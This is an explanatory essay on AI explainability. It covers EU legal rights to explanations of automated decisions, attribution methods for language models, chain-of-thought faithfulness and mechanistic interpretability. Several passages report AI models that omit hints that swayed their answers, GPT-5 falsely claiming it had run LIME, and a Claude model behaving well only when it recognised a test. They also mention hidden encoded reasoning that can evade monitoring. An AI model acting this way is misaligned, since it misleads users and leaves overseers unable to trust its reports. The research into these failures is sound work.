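The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union through a dispute in Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good. An Austrian court decided that the agency owed her meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked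 the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the decision must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

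Companies can't refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law that generally excludes access when trade secrets are involved is incompatible with the GDPR.

Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion has therefore proved largely right, although the ruling rests on Article 15, which was not central to their argument. Whether the GDPR gave a right to explanation was an open question for nine years, though Afroogh and colleagues write that it "enshrined" one in 2016. The right applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover a decision in which a person has a real say. The Court had narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it treated a credit score as a decision in itself if another company relies heavily on it.

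### Would an attribution satisfy the Court?

An attribution provides part of what the Court asks for, because it lists the data that counted and gives each item a score. But the company has to describe what it "actually applied", so the scores would have to be faithful to the model. A plausible list from another source wouldn't be enough, even if it satisfied the customer. Customers would find it hard to check whether the scores were faithful, which may be a reason for courts to involve experts.

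The bank in Bhatt and colleagues' study might tell a customer that "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and she would have no way of knowing whether that was true.

Attributions also don't reliably show how different data would have changed the result. In the bank's format, the Shapley values for "not good" would attribute 10% of the decision to "good" and count it in favour of a positive label, even though deleting the word makes that label more likely.

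A counterfactual explanation answers the Court's question more directly. It states a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "Had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have received the loan", and the company can verify it by running the model on the changed input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in 2017, while denying that the law required any. But the method can suggest changes that aren't feasible, and Bhatt and colleagues describe a healthcare organisation that had to let experts add constraints for this reason. There may also be many changes that would reverse a decision, and the company chooses which one to mention.

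### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. Unlike the separate right under the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the final decision, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

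The organisation that used the system must explain what role the system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. An attribution doesn't address the first requirement. If software ranks job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten, a rejected applicant outside the top ten needs to know that the software excluded her before anyone read her application, and a list of words from her CV wouldn't tell her that. An attribution could help with the second requirement if the recruiter just followed the ranking. If the recruiter had other main reasons, the explanation must include them, and no analysis of the model will reveal them.

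It is hard to say when this right takes effect. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the July 2026 amendments left that date in place. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already.

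However, those postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. Under the amended Article 111, the Act also doesn't apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date, December 2027, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that an applicant whom a company rejects in October 2026 can't yet rely on Article 86, and that the company could keep using the same software for years without owing anyone an explanation under it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. A court might read the provision more narrowly, since the recital behind it talks mainly about giving providers enough time. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request if the decision was automated.

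## Large language models and the reasons they give

Most of the methods described so far explain a single number, such as a credit score or the probability that a review is positive. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text instead. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and starts again. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 predictions, each based on the prompt and everything the model has already written.

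LIME and SHAP don't suit large language models well. A generated answer has no single label whose probability they could track, and the prompt may contain a whole report, whereas a classifier's input was a short review. Both methods also run the model on many altered copies of the input. Running LIME's default of 5,000 copies takes little computation with a small classifier, but explaining one answer this way is expensive when the model's owner charges for every token. However, users can ask a language model for its reasons, which they couldn't do with the classifiers of 2016.

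### Attributing a written answer

To replace the missing label, researchers usually keep the model's answer fixed and measure how much probability the model gives it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$, the score is

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, so its score is $\log 0.4 = -0.92$. Without one sentence of the prompt, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and the score falls to $\log 0.08 = -2.53$. The sentence therefore supported the answer. The second token may have stayed probable only because the first one, which is still there, gives it away.

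*ContextCite* (2024) applies LIME's idea to a score of this kind. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite divides the context into sources, removes some of them at random, and runs the model once on each shortened context to see how the probability of the original response changes. A Lasso regression then gives each source a weight, which is its attribution score. A small number of runs can be enough, because usually only a few sources matter for any one sentence of the response. ContextCite has to fit a new regression for every example, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid by learning how to attribute from the model's attention weights.

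Another difficulty is that a model's earlier sentences influence its later ones. Suppose a prompt mentions that a customer lives in Vienna, and the model writes that she is in the EU, then that the GDPR applies. "Vienna" led to the second statement largely through the first. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) notes that methods miss this indirect influence if they only add up the prompt's direct influence on each part of the response. Its method builds a graph of the influences between all the parts and follows the paths through it.

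### DeltaTrace step by step

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) attributes a whole response at once, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. It runs the model on the original prompt and then, keeping the response the same, on a reference prompt in which an end-of-text marker replaces every word whose influence is being measured. It then divides the difference in $F$ between the two runs among those words.

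It does this by going backward through the network, as gradient methods do, but it replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs. If a step in the network turns $a$ into $h$, that slope is $\Delta h / \Delta a$. In the earlier example, $\min(x, 1)$, suppose $x$ is 0 in the reference and 2 in the original. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5. Multiplying the slope by the change of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, whereas the gradient gave it 0.

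Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies two things that can both change, the attention weights $P$ and the vectors $V$ that they average. DeltaTrace divides the joint effect equally between them:

$$\Delta Y = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

The bars stand for averages of the two runs. This rule gives the Shapley values for the "not good" formula, which are +0.05 for "good" and -0.45 for "not". In the last step, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each word's vector by the slope that has reached it. The scores add up exactly to the measured difference, and a positive score means the word supported the response.

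DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many words there are to explain, while the computation required by *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) grows roughly in proportion to the number of response tokens. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the calculations for ordinary attention still grow with the square of that length. It also needs access to the network's internals, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

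Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples, using the open model Qwen3-8B. The table gives a deletion score for some of the tasks, where lower is better. FlashTrace is another recent method for long responses, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers:

| Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.286 | 0.249 |
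| Mathematics problems | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.285 | 0.351 |
| Finding eight different keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.499 |

DeltaTrace had the best score on ten of the thirteen tasks, and FlashTrace was better on the three that ask for several different keys. As with LIME on ERASER, the test favours the method, because DeltaTrace divides up the effect of masking words and the test removes words. A second, more independent test used prompts that hid a few sentences containing the answer among irrelevant text, and measured how much of those sentences appeared among the top-ranked 10% of tokens. DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more than FlashTrace.

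A good attribution shows which parts of the prompt made a response more probable. If the response contains reasoning, the attribution shows what in the prompt made that reasoning more probable, but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

### From human-written explanations to chains of thought

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Researchers were training networks to write explanations before today's language models existed. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues added human-written explanations to a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label, then wrote a sentence using those words. Camburu and colleagues trained models to write such sentences, which they presented as justifications of a model's decisions.

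But the crowd workers had explained why a label was correct, not how a network arrived at it. A network trained on their sentences is like the hospital's second program, which learned from doctors' explanations.

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on many tasks when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step before answering. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. It looks like a more reliable explanation than a justification written after the answer, because the answer could depend on it.

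In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought gives the real reasons for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options and instead argued for the wrong answer.

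### Changing the input and checking the stated reason

In most tests of self-explanations, researchers change one feature of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text instead says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the added word caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

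Each case has one of four outcomes:

| | Explanation names the change | Explanation doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | Faithful | Leaves out a cause |
| Answer stayed the same | Names something that had no effect | Faithful |

Many studies count only the cases in the first row, so a model that mentioned every inserted word would get a perfect score. Cheah and colleagues use all four outcomes, measuring the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that mentioned every inserted word, or none, would score zero on this measure. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6.

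Researchers can use this design without knowing how the network works, but it tests only the feature they chose to change. An explanation that mentions "secretly" may still be wrong about everything else.

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that the answer is C. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the faithful ones.

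*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on model family and training method than on size. Hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user were among the least acknowledged (53.9%).

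These figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, which seems too strong because final answers summarise the reasoning and leave much of it out anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

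Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test, which counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. They argue that a network's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can express, so every explanation leaves something out, and an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful. In some of the models they tested, over half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When they let models use more computation, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought even if the text never mentions it.

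This is a good reason not to treat 25% as a general rate of faithfulness, but a less convincing defence of the explanations that fail the test. An explanation that omits the sentence "the answer is C" doesn't tell a person why the model chose C. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought doesn't need to describe every internal computation, but they require it to include all the causally important factors.

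Many researchers still rely on chains of thought to explain how a model worked. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on them in this way. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did. These figures are rough because they come from a language model's judgements of excerpts.

Reasoning that omits some causes can still help people monitor a model for signs of misbehaviour. A model's reasoning is called monitorable if a reader can detect such signs in it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

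### Self-explanations compared with post-hoc methods

Hint tests measure how often self-explanations fail, but not whether another method would have done better. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, June 2026) compared self-explanations with other methods on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop's database is the "Nikon D750" in another's. The study used ten datasets and three models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B.

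The researchers asked each model for its answer, a score for each part of the records, and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. They then ran the model on the edited pair to measure validity, the share of counterfactuals that did reverse the answer. When the edits changed whole fields, such as the product name, validity ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 for self-explanations and from 0.82 to 1 for post-hoc methods and a hybrid.

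The post-hoc methods have an advantage because they keep trying edits until the answer changes. One of them, CERTA, had a validity of 1 in every case. A model that writes a counterfactual in a single response can't test it first. The comparison still shows that a user who accepts the model's counterfactual without checking it will often be wrong.

The scores for the parts of the records had a similar problem. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts, performance fell much faster with post-hoc scores than with those from self-explanations, although this test again favours methods that work by altering the input. The self-explanations also changed with the wording of the prompt. Rankings from different prompts often had a Kendall's τ between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5.

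Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. GPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME, and even gave the formula for the proximity kernel. But LIME requires many runs on altered records, and none took place. In some responses GPT-5 instead called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a simple comparison of the two records and said it had not run LIME in full. Llama's descriptions varied from one record to the next. Claude's account is the most believable, but its consistency doesn't prove that it is accurate. When researchers traced how an earlier Claude model did an addition, they found that its explanation left out part of the method it had used.

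The hybrid method, ELLMER, uses self-explanations only as suggestions. It collects the parts of the records that the model names most often under three different prompts, and a post-hoc method then searches only among those. Its results were close to those of the full search, and it used far fewer tokens. This seems a sensible way to combine the two, since a wrong suggestion wastes some queries but the final explanation still comes from running the model.

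### Training models to name what changed their answers

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues tried to make self-explanations more faithful through training. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", and recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer. The model then wrote an explanation and received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them would have received the same average reward as one that never did.

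The table shows the correlation described above, before and after training. The last column is for datasets that the training did not include:

| Model | Insertion | Before | After | After, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

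Training clearly worked on familiar data, but for random words almost none of the improvement carried over to new datasets. More of it carried over for opinions, perhaps because they always take a similar form. Cheah and colleagues report that training Llama on random words improved its results on opinions, with a correlation of 0.178. In their table, however, 0.178 is the score on random words for the model trained on opinions. The model trained on random words scored only 0.057 on opinions. Their argument that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure therefore depends on a result that isn't in the table.

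One of their examples suggests that part of the gain may come from wording. Qwen had to decide whether a description of a model posing as a soccer player implies that "a model is smilingly doing a shoot". It answered "yes" when "smilingly" was left out and "maybe" when it was included. Even before training, Qwen explained that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which seems to be exactly the right reason. But the automatic check didn't count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly", so the explanation failed. After training on opinions, Qwen wrote "smilingly" and passed.

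The researchers created the labels only once, before training, by determining which insertions changed the model's answers. They acknowledge that these labels can become outdated as training changes the model.

In a simpler kind of training, the model only had to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. Qwen learned to do this fairly well for random words on familiar data (a correlation of 0.552, up from 0.239). But models trained this way still didn't name the influential words when they explained their answers, so the ability to detect an influence is evidently not enough to make a model disclose it.

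### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Explanations can also be added to the examples in a prompt to help a model answer new questions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model. The study gave four models six solved examples and measured their accuracy on new questions. On common-sense questions, average accuracy was 79.1% without explanations, 75.3% with the model's own, 77.3% with human ones and 79.9% with those by GPT-4o-mini. On a test of recognising sarcasm, the model's own explanations lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 55.6%, while those by another model, o3-mini, raised it to 81.4%.

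This provides little evidence about whether self-explanations are faithful. The examples were questions that the model had originally got wrong, and it wrote its explanations after being told the correct answer. The explanations were therefore arguments for a given answer, much like those in e-SNLI.

The researchers measured faithfulness separately, in two ways, and found that choosing the most faithful self-explanations raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. More worryingly, the two measures disagreed about roughly half of the explanations. The cut-off may explain part of the disagreement, since the first measure counts only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the second counted three quarters as faithful, the two would have to disagree on at least half. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar problem with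 chains of thought. Training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness didn't consistently improve its results on the others.

### Rationales in 2016 and self-explanations now

Lei and colleagues claimed in 2016 that their rationales were sufficient for the prediction, and they built the model so that the second network received nothing else from the text. People who use a chain of thought as an explanation make a larger claim, which is that the text describes how the model got from the question to the answer. But the design guarantees less. If $z$ is a rationale, $r$ a chain of thought and $\hat{y}$ the answer, the two models compute

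$$\text{rationale: } p(\hat{y} \mid z) \qquad\qquad \text{chain of thought: } p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

The second formula still contains the whole prompt $x$, so a language model can use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in $r$. The second network of 2016, by contrast, could not use a word outside the rationale. Barez and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction, so the right answer cannot have come from the written steps alone.

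The older guarantee was also weaker than it looked, because the first network could classify the whole review and pass on the result by selecting a dash. Language models may be able to do something similar. Young cites work showing that they can encode reasoning in a chain of thought in a form readers don't recognise.

The precision that Lei and colleagues reported measures agreement with people, while Anthropic's 25% measures how often a model disclosed a planted hint. The two numbers can't be compared, so they don't show that rationales are more faithful than self-explanations. A rationale also leaves out how the model used the selected words, which a self-explanation is meant to describe.

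For someone checking an answer, the more practical difference is that a rationale consists of words from the document, while a self-explanation may contain claims that appear nowhere in it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking study in which people validating a model's verdicts generally considered the underlying evidence more reliable than the explanations.

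## Looking for the computation inside the network

Hint tests can show that a language model left something out of its explanation, but neither they nor attributions show how the model reached its answer. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", high attribution scores for "capital" and "Dallas" would show that both words mattered, but not whether the model first worked out the state or had memorised the answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to settle such questions by identifying the computations inside a network that produce its output.

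Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with the activity that represented California in a version of the sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The swap provides better evidence than most deletion tests. The prompt stays intact, and the researchers predict one particular new answer, which a damaged network would be unlikely to give by accident. Serrano and Smith also changed the inside of a network when they removed attention weights in 2019, but they only tested whether the answer would change. The swap doesn't rule out the use of memorised answers, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses a more direct route alongside the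 two-step one.

### Tracing in three steps

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Besides attention, a transformer has layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one by one explains little. They may respond this way because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them.

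The first step is to find better units. The researchers train a second network to imitate the layers of neurons using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Such a set is often called a sparse dictionary. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at one word, the features $a^{\ell}$ and the imitation $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the neurons' output are

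$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real output and penalises active features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. People label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

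The second step traces how the features in one prompt led to the output. The researchers hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5, it contributes 3. If the only other feature contributes -1, the total input to $t$ is 2. The resulting network of influences is called an attribution graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts usually leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

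The graph is only a hypothesis about the model, so the third step is to test it. The researchers change a group of features inside the original model, for example by setting each one to the negative of its normal value. They then check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed several routes from the numbers to the answer. In one, which dealt with rough size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In another, which dealt only with the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair, which led to one for sums ending in 5. The answer 95 fits both results, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

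The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this step because a feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. Suppose a feature adds a score for the first number to a score for the second. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same sum as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to a pair that sums to 4 or 6.

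The tests mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for either last digit disrupted the last-digit route but left most of the rough-size route intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these answers.

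A more surprising test involved a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too, although the text contained no explicit addition problem. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This result makes it much less likely that the feature was peculiar to one prompt.

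They also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a separate process that adjusted its weights until the answers were right.

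The schoolbook account is partly right, because the model seems to look up 6+9. But it leaves out the rough estimate, for which the tests provide evidence. That the model never carries a 1 is harder to prove, since the graph shows only part of the computation. A hint test could not have revealed any of this, because the only inputs were the two numbers and the explanation mentioned both.

### Where the tracing fails

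Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement of their own method, and they chose the published cases from the successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

The attribution-graph method holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to trace what determines the attention weights, though many questions about attention remain open.

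The dictionary also misses part of the neurons' output. The graph represents the missing part with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Claude refused, but the graph showed almost nothing except error nodes at the disguised words. This is a serious gap for safety work, because attackers are likely to write unusual prompts.

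Graphs normally show only active features, but inactive features can also matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why Claude made up an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

Labels can be wrong too. Based on ordinary texts, the researchers first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" stood for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. An exhaustive check like this isn't possible for a feature connected with, say, refusing requests, because there is no complete list of cases.

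### Another surrogate to test

The tracing describes a replacement model, in which features stand in for Claude's neurons, rather than Claude itself. LIME also relies on a surrogate, but its surrogate only has to match the black box's outputs, while the replacement model has to match the output of every layer of neurons. Tracing the replacement model is therefore much more likely to show a difference between two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways.

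The replacement model still doesn't match the original very well. Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller, 18-layer language model on words that it predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model had the same most likely next word in 50% of cases. To study one prompt, they therefore add back the part of each layer's output that the replacement misses, which makes it agree exactly with the original on that prompt. They compare this to approximating a curve at one point, where the match is perfect but doesn't show what happens when something changes.

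Even a replacement model that copied every layer perfectly might do so by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested separately for what they call "mechanistic faithfulness". They removed individual features and measured the effects on others. The sizes of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions, where 1 would mean that the graph had ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same changes in the replacement and original models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

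The tests on individual graphs are also less strict than they sound. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer at which the change had the largest effect. Some changes had to be unnaturally strong. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity to turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym. A network in this state may behave oddly, just as a classifier may when given a sentence with half its words missing. However, the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the result.

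### Amodei's target

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed these results in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped to build something like an MRI scanner for AI, which could check a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. He was less sure that this would be soon enough, because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

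Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, even a small model might contain a billion concepts. As practical evidence, he cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also said Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from explaining decisions, which gave him a business reason for optimism as well as a scientific one.

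The share of prompts that the tracing explains doesn't show how close Anthropic is to this target. A developer could explain most answers and still miss a dangerous tendency, or detect one without being able to explain most answers.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reached a much less hopeful conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, a related kind of dictionary that breaks a network's internal activity into features. They argued that if these features captured what a model represents, they should already be useful for some practical task. The team used them to try to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways not found in the training data. A classifier using a few of the features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal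 activity.

One person replied to their post that even a perfect dictionary might not help with this task, so the result was a poor test of the features. The team answered that they had also changed their minds because several other applications had failed and the dictionaries had known defects, such as missing features. If the dictionaries were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. The features did help the team spot shortcuts in their own data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

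*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reported a more direct test. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features used to build an artificial dataset. Real networks may be organised differently from this data, and Anthropic's tracing uses another kind of dictionary, but the result still gives little reason to trust the features that sparse autoencoders find when the true ones are unknown.

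At the end of 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety problem and trying simple methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

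This is an impressive use of a model's internals, although subtracting the vector may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways, so the true rate may not be 8%. It required much less understanding than the addition case, because the researchers only needed to find a direction that affected the behaviour and didn't have to explain step by step how the model detects a test.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once argued that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. He withdrew that claim in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead". But Nanda hasn't given up on the field. In the interview he called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for combining several imperfect methods.

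One researcher objected to the change in a reply to the team's announcement, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team allows for exploratory projects, but wants them to face a practical test before long. This condition seems reasonable, given how long researchers worked on attributions before testing them properly.

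### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Other critics think the aim itself is mistaken. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can only absorb a short explanation. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They conclude that any readable account must leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

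Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a large model, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They propose instead studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

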